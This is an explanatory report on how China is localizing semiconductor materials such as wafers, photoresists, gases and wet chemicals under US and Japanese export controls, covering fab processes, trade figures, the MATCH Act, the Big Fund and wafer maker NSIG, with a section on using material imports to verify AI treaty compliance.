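# China's localization of semiconductor materials and chemicals under export restrictions

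## What materials does a chip factory use, and what could their movement reveal?

Semiconductor materials are the wafers, chemicals, gases, metals and patterned plates that a chip factory, or fab, needs to make chips. Plants in China buy more of them than plants anywhere except Taiwan. But Chinese fabs have long depended on suppliers in Japan, the United States, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan for the most demanding materials. Since the United States and several allies began restricting sales of chip technology to China, Chinese companies and the Chinese state have been trying to replace those suppliers with domestic ones, which the industry calls localization. Estimates of their progress vary widely.

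Most of the interest in localization is commercial or military, but localization also affects how countries could check each other's compliance with a treaty that limits advanced AI. AI systems train and run on large numbers of chips, so such a treaty would probably have to cover the factories that make them, called fabs. Outsiders are more likely to notice a fab that imports its materials than one that buys them domestically. How much more likely depends on what the materials are, how fast a fab uses them and who makes them.

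### One wafer through the fab

The first material a chip factory buys is the wafer, a thin disc of crystalline silicon that is 300 mm across in most modern fabs. A specialist company grows a single crystal from molten silicon, saws it into discs and polishes them until they are extremely smooth.

The fab cleans the wafer first and again many times afterward. It uses high-purity acids, bases, solvents and their mixtures, which the industry calls wet chemicals. Ammonia with hydrogen peroxide removes particles, hydrochloric acid with hydrogen peroxide dissolves metal contaminants, and dilute hydrofluoric acid strips the thin oxide layer that forms on silicon in air.

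The fab next deposits a thin film on the wafer. For an insulating or semiconducting film, it usually feeds in gases such as silane and ammonia, or a precursor, which is a chemical that reacts on the wafer to form the film. For a metal film, it often uses a sputtering target, which is a high-purity metal plate. A plasma knocks atoms off the plate, and they settle on the wafer.

The fab then spins on a coat of photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid that records the circuit pattern. In the lithography machine, light shines through a photomask (a patterned plate, also called a reticle), and lenses shrink the pattern onto the resist. Li (2023) explains in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, written for the Dutch lithography company ASML, that light makes a positive resist more soluble and a negative resist less so. Chipmakers mostly use the positive kind because it has higher resolution.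 A fab uses up resist but can reuse a mask for many thousands of exposures, though every patterned layer of every chip design needs at least one mask of its own.

Developer, normally a weak alkaline solution, washes away the soluble resist and leaves openings. The fab etches the film beneath through these openings, either in a bath of wet chemicals or, for fine features, with a plasma of gases such as fluorocarbons or chlorine. It uses some openings for doping instead, in which a machine fires ions of boron, phosphorus or arsenic into the silicon to change how it conducts. The ions come from gases such as diborane, phosphine and arsine. The fab then strips off the leftover resist with more chemicals and cleans the wafer again.

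Polishing matters most in the wiring. According to *Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an application note from MKS, an American maker of instruments for fabs, a fab usually etches trenches into an insulating film, fills them with metal, and polishes off the excess. The polishing step, called chemical mechanical planarization (CMP), consumes a slurry of fine abrasive particles in a reactive liquid and wears out the pad that rubs the slurry across the wafer. The fab repeats the sequence for each level of wiring. Li writes that a finished chip has dozens of layers and that the full process, from design to production, takes more than three months.

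### Purity and sameness

Most of these substances are common. Fertilizer plants use sulfuric acid by the tanker-load, and a fab uses the same compound but pays for acid with almost no impurities. Iron or copper atoms that reach the silicon move through it easily when the wafer heats up, and they let current leak where it should not flow. A particle on the resist can block the light and cause a break in a wire.

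Suppliers state purity in two notations. "Nines" count the nines in a percentage, so 99.999% is five nines, or 5N. Parts per trillion (ppt) count the impurity directly. The conversion is simple, because N nines leave a fraction of 10⁻ᴺ for impurities. Take eleven nines, a grade that silicon producers often quote:

100% − 99.999999999% = 0.000000001% = 10⁻¹¹ = 10 × 10⁻¹² = 10 ppt

A chemical that is 99.9999% pure ("six nines") contains a million parts per trillion (ppt) of impurities, 100,000 times as much as one with 10 ppt. Even at 10 ppt of iron, a kilogram of acid contains 10 nanograms of iron, or about 100 trillion atoms.

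A buyer cannot always convert between nines, such as 6N, and wet-chemical grades, such as G5, because they often count different things. Wet-chemical grades set a limit for each metal on a list and do not count water. Hydrofluoric acid for fabs is commonly about half water, so it would be less than one nine pure if water counted as an impurity. It can still meet G5, the highest common grade, whose metal limits are in parts per trillion. To compare a supplier's claim to have "reached 6N" or "reached G5" with a rival's, a buyer therefore needs to know the product and the list of impurities.

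Consistency between batches is probably harder to achieve than purity. A fab tunes the times, temperatures and light doses of each step to the particular material it buys. If the next drum differs slightly, the results change, and the fab may not find out until it tests the chips weeks later, after many more wafers have gone through the same step. One bad lot of material can ruin a whole batch of wafers. In the newsletter essay *Inside China’s Semiconductor Materials Catch-Up*, Liao argues that the real test of a Chinese supplier is whether it can repeatedly deliver stable batches to a demanding fab, rather than make the material once.

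Even a small failure rate at each step can ruin most of a fab's chips. If a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, independently of the rest, only 37% of chips survive. At 99.99% per step, 90% do. Fabs therefore put a new supplier's material through a long series of tests, called qualification, before they allow it into production, and they are reluctant to switch once a material works.

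### Nodes, wavelengths and multipatterning

A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres (such as 28nm or 7nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. The number once matched a dimension on the chip but is now mostly a label. The wavelength of the light used by the lithography machine is the main limit on the real dimensions. Five wavelengths matter, and each has its own class of photoresist, because a resist has to react to the light the machine produces.

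| Class | Wavelength | Source of the light | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-line | 436 nm | mercury lamp | old or coarse processes |
| i-line | 365 nm | mercury lamp | coarse layers, power chips |
| KrF | 248 nm | krypton fluoride laser | middling layers, much of memory |
| ArF | 193 nm | argon fluoride laser | fine layers, from about 90nm downward |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | tin plasma | the finest layers, from about 7nm downward |

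An advanced chip needs several of these classes. Only its finest layers need the shortest wavelength, and a fab prints the rest with older, cheaper light sources. A country that makes good KrF resist can therefore supply part of a 7nm process even if it can't supply the rest. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) is much harder than the others. An EUV machine makes its light by vaporizing 50,000 droplets of tin per second with a laser, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. ASML is the only company that ships these machines.

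The link between wavelength and feature size is a short formula. For a pattern of repeating lines, the smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) is

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and k₁ is a factor for the process that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best ArF machines put water between lens and wafer and reach an NA of 1.35, so their floor is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. The tightest wiring on a 7nm-class chip has a half-pitch of around 20 nm. One ArF exposure cannot print it. Ordinary EUV machines, with an NA of 0.33, have a floor of about 10 nm and can.

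Fabs without EUV get around the limit by multipatterning, which means forming one layer's pattern in several steps. In the simplest version, the fab exposes and etches half of the lines, coats the wafer again, and exposes and etches the other half in the gaps. That layer takes two masks, two coats of resist, two rounds of developer and two etches, with extra cleaning in between. In another version, the fab prints once, deposits a film on the sides of the printed lines and etches away the lines, leaving two side walls in place of each line. This uses less resist but more precursor and etching gas, and the fab usually has to make further exposures to trim the result.

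Material use per wafer rises in either case. If a hypothetical chip has 60 patterned layers and ten of them need three exposures each, the fab applies 80 coats of resist instead of the 60 needed for single exposures. MKS puts the process at about 500 steps for the 45nm node and more than 1,000 at 7nm, and notes that EUV can remove some of the repeated patterning. A fab that makes advanced chips without EUV should therefore use more material per wafer than one that has it.

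### Who buys and who sells

SEMI (2026), the chip industry's global trade association, put the world market for semiconductor materials at a record $73.2 billion in 2025, up 6.8% from the year before. Materials for making wafers into chips accounted for $45.8 billion, and materials for packaging the finished chips accounted for $27.4 billion. Sales of wet chemicals and lithography materials grew by double digits, which SEMI attributes to more intensive processes and tighter lithography requirements. These figures measure spending, so they can rise because of higher prices as well as larger quantities.

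Buyers in China accounted for $15.6 billion, or about 21% of the total, behind Taiwan at $21.7 billion and ahead of South Korea at $11.2 billion. China also had the fastest growth of any region, at 12.5%, according to the SEMI table reproduced in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor materials market reached a record $73.2B in 2025* (2026). The regional figures count materials by destination, regardless of who made them, and China's presumably includes purchases by foreign-owned fabs there.

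Some other totals for China are hard to reconcile with SEMI's. Liao cites unnamed industry reports that put the mainland market at $20.5 billion in 2024, or 28.4% of the world's, while SEMI's 2025 figure and growth rate imply about $13.9 billion for 2024. The reports probably define the market differently. SEMI's number is safer to use because SEMI publishes its own data and separates wafer materials from packaging.

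Japan is the leading supplier of chip materials. Its firms held roughly half of the world market in 2021, according to government data reproduced in Akabane's *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry* (2026). Their share of some materials is much higher. According to *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a survey of the industry on a Taiwanese government website, four Japanese companies (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm) have about three-quarters of the market for high-end photoresists and a near-monopoly on EUV resists. The survey lists Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan and GlobalWafers of Taiwan as the leading wafer suppliers.

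*Semiconductors*, an older, undated briefing from the American group Business Executives for National Security (BENS), gives a fuller breakdown by country. It puts Japan's share of wafer production at 56%, Taiwan's at 16%, Germany's at 14%, South Korea's at 10% and China's below 5%. For photomasks, it lists Japan at 53%, the United States at 40% and Taiwan at 7%. It also attributes about 79% of the world's raw silicon in 2016 to China. These shares will have changed since, but they show that abundant raw silicon had done little to make China a major wafer producer.

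No chipmaking country makes everything it needs. According to AEI, a modern logic chip depends on hundreds of suppliers in dozens of countries. In a survey by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, American chip companies expressed significant concern about domestic sources of bare wafers, gases and wet chemicals. Helium and neon were among the gases they most often had trouble with.

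### Input-based verification

Proposals for AI treaties rely heavily on this supply chain being narrow. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking AI chips from the factory onward to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should keep the industry concentrated so that there are fewer facilities to monitor. A party to the treaty could still evade monitoring through an undeclared fab, a chip factory it has not reported. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) acknowledges that building one in secret becomes feasible if the treaty has to detect small enough quantities of chips. Most of the suggested remedies concern machines. The notes to *Article VI*, a draft treaty text on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommend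 monitoring key inputs and give EUV machines as the example. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also list material inputs, naming silicon wafers, among the things that governments could restrict.

Input-based verification would track the kinds of supplies that export controls restrict, in order to detect undeclared chip factories (fabs). A fab buys a lithography machine once and may run it for decades, but it needs wafers, resist, gases and acids for as long as it makes chips. Each imported shipment of these supplies is an external flow, meaning that it crosses a border and leaves records with the foreign supplier and the exporting country's customs agency, where the importing government cannot easily alter them. An undeclared fab would need the same supplies as a declared one. Inspectors who knew roughly how much the declared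 fabs consume could compare that with the country's imports, and an unexplained surplus would be a reason to look further. The evidence is weaker if a fab can buy its supplies domestically, because the records then stay in the country, where its government could more easily alter them.

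## Why did export controls target chipmaking tools and largely spare materials?

Chinese fabs can still buy most foreign materials because the United States and its allies concentrated on denying them chipmaking machines. US law restricts a few materials outright, and it restricts almost any American product bound for an advanced Chinese fab. But the most technically demanding materials come mostly from Japan, where US law has little reach and the Japanese government has added few limits.

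### What US law restricts

An American exporter may need a licence because of what it sells, how the buyer will use it, or who the buyer is.

A product on the Commerce Control List may need an export licence. Each entry gives the reasons for control, and a chart shows which reasons require a licence for which countries. *The Commerce Control List*, in the government's online eCFR, uses the label EAR99 for products that the export rules cover but the list does not name. Most of these can go to an ordinary Chinese buyer without a licence.

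For photoresist, the licence requirement for China starts at wavelengths just below ArF's 193 nm. Base's *ECCN 3C002*, on a website that republishes the control list, shows national-security controls on EUV resists, other positive resists for wavelengths under 193 nm, and sensitive electron-beam resists. Exporting any of these to China requires a licence. Base's *ECCN 3C992* covers positive resists for 193 to 370 nm, which includes ArF, KrF and i-line, but only for anti-terrorism reasons, which do not require a licence for China. The list is therefore strictest on EUV resist, which Chinese fabs have little use for because the Dutch government decided in 2019 not to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China.

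Few other materials are on the list. The index on Base includes high-resistivity substrates, wafers with layers of silicon carbide or gallium nitride, and certain silicon and germanium compounds. The entries for those compounds cover isotopically purified material for quantum computing, so they don't apply to ordinary silane. The list also includes very pure phosphine and arsine, two doping gases, but not ordinary polished silicon wafers, sulfuric acid or polishing slurry.

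The rule on end uses is much broader. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, a seller needs a licence for any item subject to US rules if it knows that an advanced fab in China will use the item to develop or make chips. "Advanced" means roughly 16nm and below for logic chips, plus the denser kinds of memory. If the seller knows only that the buyer makes chips, and not which node, it needs a licence for listed electronics materials but not for unlisted ones. For a buyer that is not on the Entity List, the rules work out as follows:

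| American product | Mature Chinese fab | Chinese fab, node unknown | Advanced Chinese fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV resist | licence | licence | licence |
| Positive i-line, KrF or ArF resist | no licence | licence | licence |
| Unlisted material, such as sulfuric acid | no licence | no licence | licence |

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally applies a presumption of denial to licences to supply Chinese-owned fabs. But it reviews applications case by case when a foreign product that needs no such licence does the same job. Many Japanese chemicals would probably meet that test, so an American chemical supplier can argue for case-by-case review on grounds that aren't available to the maker of a unique machine.

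The Entity List is the US government's list of organisations to which exports need a licence. It includes SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The restrictions apply to listed buyers regardless of which process node their fabs run. For some listed fabs, BIS applies Entity List terms in place of the end-use rule.

US export controls cover only goods "subject to" US rules, which are goods from the United States, foreign goods with enough controlled American content, and some foreign goods that derive directly from American technology. A resist that a Japanese company mixes in Japan from Japanese resin usually falls outside all three categories. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) extended US authority over foreign-made products in December 2024, it targeted chipmaking equipment.

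### The options in 2021

The idea of restricting materials predates the main US controls, which began in October 2022. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared ways to slow China's construction of fabs. The simplest was to control lithography machines alone. If the Netherlands refused to take part, the United States and Japan could lead controls on other tools, such as ion implanters and inspection machines. With full participation, the countries could control every tool that China could not make. Khan's "Option 2" would add photoresists, photomasks and mask-making machines, and a further option would cut Chinese fabs off from chip design software.

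Khan gives practical reasons for starting with lithography. Only the Netherlands and Japan make the relevant scanners. Each type of scanner serves a known range of nodes, so officials can write a clear threshold, and a fab that can't get the scanner has no reason to buy the rest of the production line. Diversion is also unlikely, because the machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the maker's engineers to install them. A drum of acid would be easier to divert because it has none of these properties.

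Khan argued that resists and masks are also specific to nodes, so governments could easily tell which ones to control. This is true of masks, since each is made for one chip design, but only roughly true of resists. A ban on all ArF resist would affect many ordinary chips as well as AI chips.

The brief also said a control was worth imposing only if China could not make the product and all the producing countries applied the control together. Khan listed the United States, Japan and South Korea for photoresist, and those three plus Taiwan for photomasks. That is a larger coalition than controls on lithography tools would require, and the United States would not be its most important member.

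### How good are the reasons for sparing materials?

The availability of alternative suppliers is a good reason for sparing some materials but not others. Many companies in several countries sell wet chemicals and common gases, so a ban by one government would mostly move the orders elsewhere. But Japanese companies dominate high-end resist, so Japan could do most of the damage alone. The United States could not, and it also has less legal leverage here than over tools. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that Dutch and Japanese machines all depend on some American technology, which is the basis for the United States' claim to a say over their sale.

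Japanese firms' dependence on Chinese customers is a weaker explanation for sparing materials than it seems, because toolmakers depend on China too. Huxiu's *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (2026) ("Japan does not dare cut off photoresist"), a column on a Chinese business site, puts China's photoresist market at $771 million in 2024, or 28.2% of world demand. Losing those sales would hurt resist makers, which spread heavy research costs over few buyers. But ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. That is many times the value of China's entire photoresist market, and governments still restricted ASML's best machines.

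Khan expected a ban to cause suppliers small long-term losses, because fabs elsewhere would buy the same materials to make the chips that China couldn't. This holds only if the ban stops Chinese production. If Chinese fabs switch to Chinese photoresist and keep producing, the Japanese suppliers lose those sales permanently.

Fear of retaliation is reasonable, though restraint has not protected Japan much. Relations worsened in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. By June 2026, China had put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). In September it began demanding deposits of up to 99.2% on Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas for depositing films (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests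 as China slaps new measures against its exports*). Japan had not announced a ban on photoresist at the time. China could still do more, such as withhold rare earths, so a ban would add to a risk that Japan already faces.

The most serious objection to a ban is that it would speed up localization by forcing fabs to test domestic products they would otherwise avoid. Khan expected the opposite, at least for a time, because Chinese firms would lose foreign samples to copy and foreign engineers to learn from. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how close the Chinese substitute is. A ban helps local suppliers take over the market if they already make a passable product, but mostly causes damage if they have nothing to sell. Sparing materials delays localization at best, though, because the threat of a ban already has some of the same effect. Beijing has been pushing fabs toward qualified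 local suppliers in anticipation of sanctions, according to TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025), which relays the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*.

### Leverage that runs out every few months

The case for restricting materials is that fabs use them up. Khan compared photoresist to ink cartridges. Without new resist, a fab may have to cut output within months even if all its machines still work.

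TrendForce, citing *Commercial Times*, says that high-end resist keeps for only three to six months, which makes stockpiling nearly impossible. It also says that a temporary pause in deliveries by the Japanese supplier Shin-Etsu in 2021 reportedly cut SMIC's "efficiency" by around 20%. The figure is second-hand and the report doesn't define efficiency, so it is better evidence that a pause does harm than of how much harm it does.

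The argument is weaker for other materials. Wafers and metal targets keep far longer than resist, so a fab that expected a cut-off could stockpile them. The leverage from withholding materials is also hard to use twice, because a fab that has experienced one cut-off will pay a lot to avoid another. That leverage shrinks each time a Chinese product passes qualification, whether or not any fab has used the product.

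### Japan's controls and the Korean precedent

Japan's restrictions have followed the American emphasis on tools. According to Huxiu, Japan placed 23 kinds of advanced chipmaking equipment under export control in July 2023. It widened its controls on semiconductor and quantum technology in January 2025, and that April it added more items, including technology for gate-all-around transistors, the newest transistor design. None of these steps covered photoresist. Japanese EUV resist probably needs a licence anyway, because the American entry for it follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control pact that Japan has also joined. That entry does not cover the ArF and KrF resists that Chinese fabs use in quantity.

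Japan has restricted exports of chip chemicals before. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, it began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide, a film used in displays. The Japanese government cited security concerns and denied that it was retaliating. It approved some exports within weeks. Korean fabs kept running, and Japan lifted the measure in 2023.

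The scare led Korea to spend heavily on substitutes. Korean suppliers such as Soulbrain took much of the hydrogen fluoride business from Japanese firms. Huxiu reports that Korea now has a fairly complete supply of ArF resist, with companies such as Dongjin Semichem selling to Samsung and other leading fabs, but is still one or two generations behind Japan in EUV resist.

Japan's mild restriction set off a lot of localization in Korea, but seven years were not enough to localize the hardest product. Korean suppliers could test their products in some of the best fabs in the world, but Korean fabs went on buying from Japan under licence. Chinese suppliers would have less help with testing, but they would have captive customers if Japan stopped selling. Huxiu suggests that China could buy resist from Korea instead. This assumes that Seoul would not join the ban and that Chinese fabs could qualify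 the Korean formulas before their stocks ran out.

### The cut-off that customs data did not show

Rumours that Japan had stopped selling resist to China have spread at least twice. In mid-November 2025, posts on Chinese social media named Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical, but TrendForce notes that Canon and Nikon make lithography machines and Mitsubishi Chemical sells only a raw material for resist. *Commercial Times* then reported that Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka had paused ArF shipments to certain Chinese fabs. Its industry sources explained that Shin-Etsu was short of KrF capacity and had limited supplies to smaller customers. On December 3, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, reportedly denied that exports had stopped.

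According to the July 2026 version, the four big Japanese suppliers had refused all new Chinese orders for ArF and EUV resist, cut back on KrF, and withdrawn their engineers from Chinese fabs. Imports of "semiconductor-grade" resist from Japan had supposedly fallen 95% in the first quarter, to 111.3 tonnes, with none in February.

Huxiu checked the claim against Chinese customs data, which show photoresist imports from Japan of 1,622, 1,495, 1,958, 1,910 and 1,939 tonnes in January to May 2026. These figures rule out a general stop, but not a stop in ArF or EUV resist, which they don't list separately. If China normally bought 50 tonnes of ArF resist a month from Japan, losing all of it would lower the monthly total by about 3%. That would be hard to detect in a total that fell 8% from January to February and rose 31% the month after.

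Most of the tonnage may not be for chips. At this rate China would import about 21,000 tonnes from Japan in a year. Even if those imports accounted for the entire $771 million market, their average price would be $36 a kilogram, which is very low for chip-grade resist. The total probably includes cheaper resist for displays and circuit boards. The lack of any report of such a large event on the four companies' websites or in the Japanese trade press is better evidence against the July rumour.

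An inspector would also struggle to find an undeclared fab using published customs totals, because the fab's photoresist imports would be hard to distinguish from normal monthly variation. The inspector would need exporters' records of what they sold and to whom.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, now before Congress, would write tighter tool controls into law. It would cover machines that China cannot make in volume at comparable quality, along with components such as light sources and radio-frequency generators. The April 2026 committee text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would require a licence to sell these anywhere in China, which officials would refuse by default, with an exception for existing foreign-owned plants. Servicing would also need a licence. Allies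 would have 240 days to match the rules before the United States extended its authority over their companies' products.

Servicing chipmaking tools provides some of the continuing leverage that supporters of materials controls want. According to ChinaTalk, toolmakers keep staff at fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts, and some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without these staff. ChinaTalk doubts this because most of the engineers are Chinese and could keep doing the work for another employer.

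The April text does not name materials, but it would probably cover them. Besides the tool controls, it would restrict shipments of every "applicable item" to advanced Chinese fabs and to certain named companies, which ChinaTalk identifies as SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. An applicable item is anything that is, or can be made, subject to US export rules. This includes foreign products with any controlled American content, and products of foreign plants that are themselves derived from American technology. Resist from a Japanese factory with enough American equipment might therefore qualify. If it did, and Japan did not restrict its sale to SMIC, the US government would try to do so.

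The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. In July, Beijing had denounced the plan to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first backed the plan on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the bills. The negotiated version would give allies 150 days to align and require companies such as ASML to get US permission to service restricted tools in China. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, so it was unclear whether the broad definition of an applicable item had survived.

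## How does the Chinese state support domestic materials suppliers?

The Chinese state buys shares in materials suppliers, taxes them lightly, protects some of them from imports and presses fabs to use their products. The best-known instrument is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. Most of the Big Fund's money has gone to fabs, and materials suppliers have probably received only about 5% of the money from its first two phases.

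### The three phases of the Big Fund

The Big Fund consists of three companies that the state set up to buy stakes in chip businesses. Published accounts often mix up their sizes. The third phase is the one with 344 billion yuan, but some accounts give that figure for the second.

| Phase | Registered | Registered capital |
|---|---|---|
| I | 26 September 2014 | 98.72 billion yuan, cut to 80.72 billion in December 2025 |
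| II | 22 October 2019 | 204.15 billion yuan |
| III | 24 May 2024 | 344 billion yuan |

The Phase I figures come from SMIC's share-issue filing (2026), where SMIC had to describe the fund's history because it was buying an asset from the fund. The Phase II and Phase III figures come from the national company registry, as reported by the broker GF Securities (2019) for Phase II and by TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024) for Phase III.

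Phase I also raised more than its registered capital. Huanqiu's state-media article *官宣!国家大基金三期成立,AI相关芯片或成为新的投资重点* puts the amount at about 138.7 billion yuan. The extra 40 billion apparently came from preferred shares. The three phases together raised about 687 billion yuan, which explains why *Semiconductors*, by the Berlin think tank MERICS, says China has "invested" more than 686 billion yuan through the fund since 2014. But this is the amount that shareholders have promised, and much of Phase III is still unspent. The timeline on the same page overstates Phases II and III tenfold in yuan, though its euro figures are about right.

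The Finance Ministry was the largest shareholder in Phase I, with 36.47%, according to SMIC's filing. The investment arm of China Development Bank, a state policy bank, held 22.29%, and the state tobacco monopoly held 11.14%. Investment companies owned by Beijing, Shanghai and Wuhan also invested. Phase III relies more on banks. China Daily (2024) reports that six state-owned commercial lenders planned to contribute 114 billion yuan, about a third of the total and nearly twice the Finance Ministry's share.

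Those banks don't have to pay at once. ICBC, the largest of them, has ten years to pay its 21.5 billion yuan, according to its May 2024 *Announcement on External Investment*. The fund can therefore commit a large sum long before any supplier receives it, which helps to reconcile two accounts of Phase III. Levi Li's *China's Big Fund Phase 3* reports that it launched with a 160 billion yuan investment in 2025. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) says it has disbursed money slowly because officials have been cautious since corruption scandals at the earlier phases.

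The fund usually takes minority stakes. GF Securities counted about 70 Phase I projects, in 23 listed and 29 unlisted companies. The fund bought shares on the market or in private deals, helped companies pay for acquisitions, and put money into smaller funds. It also sells stakes. In 2024, Phase I took in 16.4 billion yuan more from its investing activities than it spent on them, and it reported an unaudited net profit of 26.6 billion yuan. Unlike a grant programme, Phase I can return capital to its shareholders, as it did in 2025.

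### How much went to materials

GF Securities, using a count by the trade outlet JW Insights, says 67% of Phase I investment went to chip manufacturing, 17% to design, 10% to packaging and 6% to equipment and materials together. If the percentages apply to all 138.7 billion yuan, fabs got about 93 billion and equipment and materials shared about 8 billion. Huanqiu quotes another broker, Huaxin Securities, as saying that the first two phases concentrated on equipment and materials. For Phase I, that can be true only if the JW Insights count is badly wrong.

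Phase II was supposed to correct the imbalance. In a 2019 note for the broker Guosen Securities, Ouyang and Tang inferred from a speech by the fund's president that Phase II would favor equipment and materials. The president named machines including etchers, film-deposition tools and lithography scanners, but mentioned materials mainly to say that suppliers should develop them closely with their users. By late 2023, Phase II had put more than 55 billion yuan into nearly 40 companies, according to TrendForce, which also noted growing investment in equipment and materials. But about a quarter of the total, 14.5 billion yuan, went to a single memory-chip fab in Hefei.

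No official breakdown separates materials from equipment, so any total is a guess. Suppose that the two together doubled their share to 12% in Phase II, that the fund invests everything it raised, and that materials take half of the joint share in both phases. Then materials get

0.03 × 138.7 + 0.06 × 204.2 ≈ 16 billion yuan

or about 5% of the two phases. Doubling the Phase II share again would bring this to only 8% or so. American Affairs, whose essay is about toolmakers, describes localizing equipment as Beijing's top industrial priority, so Phase III may not change the order much.

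Materials plants generally cost much less than fabs, so materials suppliers' small share of the fund's money is less of a disadvantage than it looks. Suppliers also gain customers when the fund pays for new fabs, which may be its largest contribution to a Chinese acid or slurry company.

### From purchase to result at National Silicon Industry Group

The Big Fund and Shanghai government entities founded National Silicon Industry Group (NSIG), a silicon wafer maker in Shanghai, in December 2015. NSIG listed on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange board for technology companies, in April 2020, and its shares nearly tripled on the first day. The Big Fund still owned about a fifth of the company in 2023.

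The listing made it easy for NSIG to raise more money. In February 2022 it sold 240 million new shares for 5 billion yuan and assigned 1.5 billion yuan of the proceeds to a project for high-end 300 mm wafers, according to an NSIG notice on the use of the proceeds (2022). NSIG ran the project through a chain of subsidiaries in which outside investors could take stakes directly, and Phase II of the Big Fund did so. According to its disclosure statement (2025), Phase II agreed in May 2025 to exchange its stake for shares in NSIG, the listed parent. NSIG's draft report on the deal (2025) lists six other sellers, several of them state-backed. The exchange replaced Phase II's stake in an unlisted subsidiary with shares it could eventually sell on the market.

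This support succeeded in building capacity. By the end of 2025, NSIG's 300 mm wafer plants in Shanghai and Taiyuan could make 850,000 wafers a month, according to Li Shuying (2026), an analyst at Guosen Securities. NSIG's revenue from these wafers grew 15.8% that year.

Financially it has gone badly. The Shanghai Stock Exchange asked NSIG to explain its losses, and NSIG's reply of July 2026 gives prices and costs as an index, with the 2024 price set at 100:

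| 300 mm wafers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 100.00 | 91.17 |
| Cost | 109.80 | 104.84 |
| Gross margin | −9.80% | −14.99% |

NSIG cut its cost per wafer by 4.5%, but the price fell by more. If revenue rose 15.8% while the price fell 8.8%, NSIG must have sold about 27% more wafers, each at a loss. Its net loss grew from 971 million yuan in 2024 to 1.51 billion in 2025, though a 400 million yuan goodwill write-down accounts for much of the increase. NSIG will pay no dividend, according to its annual report summary (2026).

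The Big Fund has probably made a large gain on NSIG, because it invested well before the 2022 share sale. Buyers in that sale had roughly broken even by April 2026, when the share price was 20.80 yuan, almost exactly what they had paid. That price valued NSIG at 68.7 billion yuan, more than 18 times its annual revenue. Meanwhile, NSIG's customers have been buying wafers for less than they cost to make, and its shareholders, many of them state bodies, have covered the difference.

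### Plans, taxes and local money

China's industrial plans have set targets for chip materials since at least 2014, but few are specific. The State Council's chip guidelines of that year, which led to the Big Fund, called for production lines to be using Chinese 300 mm wafers by 2015 and for key Chinese equipment and materials to enter international supply chains by 2020. *Made in China 2025*, the industrial strategy published in 2015, aimed for China to supply 40% of its core components and key basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. People sometimes quote that target as a localization rate for chip materials, but it covered manufacturing as a whole. The five-year plan for 2021–2025 named high-purity sputtering targets among the materials to develop. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in several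 fields, including chips and advanced materials.

Under tax rules from 2020, an approved materials company pays no corporate income tax for two years from its first profitable year, and half the normal 25% rate for the next three. Fabs that make chips at 28nm or below can be exempt for up to ten years. The relief is worth little to a company like NSIG in years when it makes no profit.

One of the tax breaks works against local suppliers. Qualifying fabs can import materials duty-free when Chinese companies can't make them or can't make them well enough. This lowers costs for fabs, but it also means that tariffs don't protect a Chinese materials company while its product is still inferior, when it would need protection most.

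Local governments add their own money. In January 2026 Shanghai chose 17 new investment funds to support, four of them for chips and the rest for biomedicine and AI. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) reports that the city's parent funds would contribute 4.71 billion yuan of the new funds' combined 22.89 billion. A 5 billion yuan chip fund launched in Shenzhen in October 2025, according to MERICS. Local funding probably totals more than these examples suggest, because many cities have such funds. Huanqiu credits Phase I of the Big Fund with drawing in over 500 billion yuan from local and private funds, and Phase II with almost 600 billion, though some of that money would surely have gone into chips anyway.

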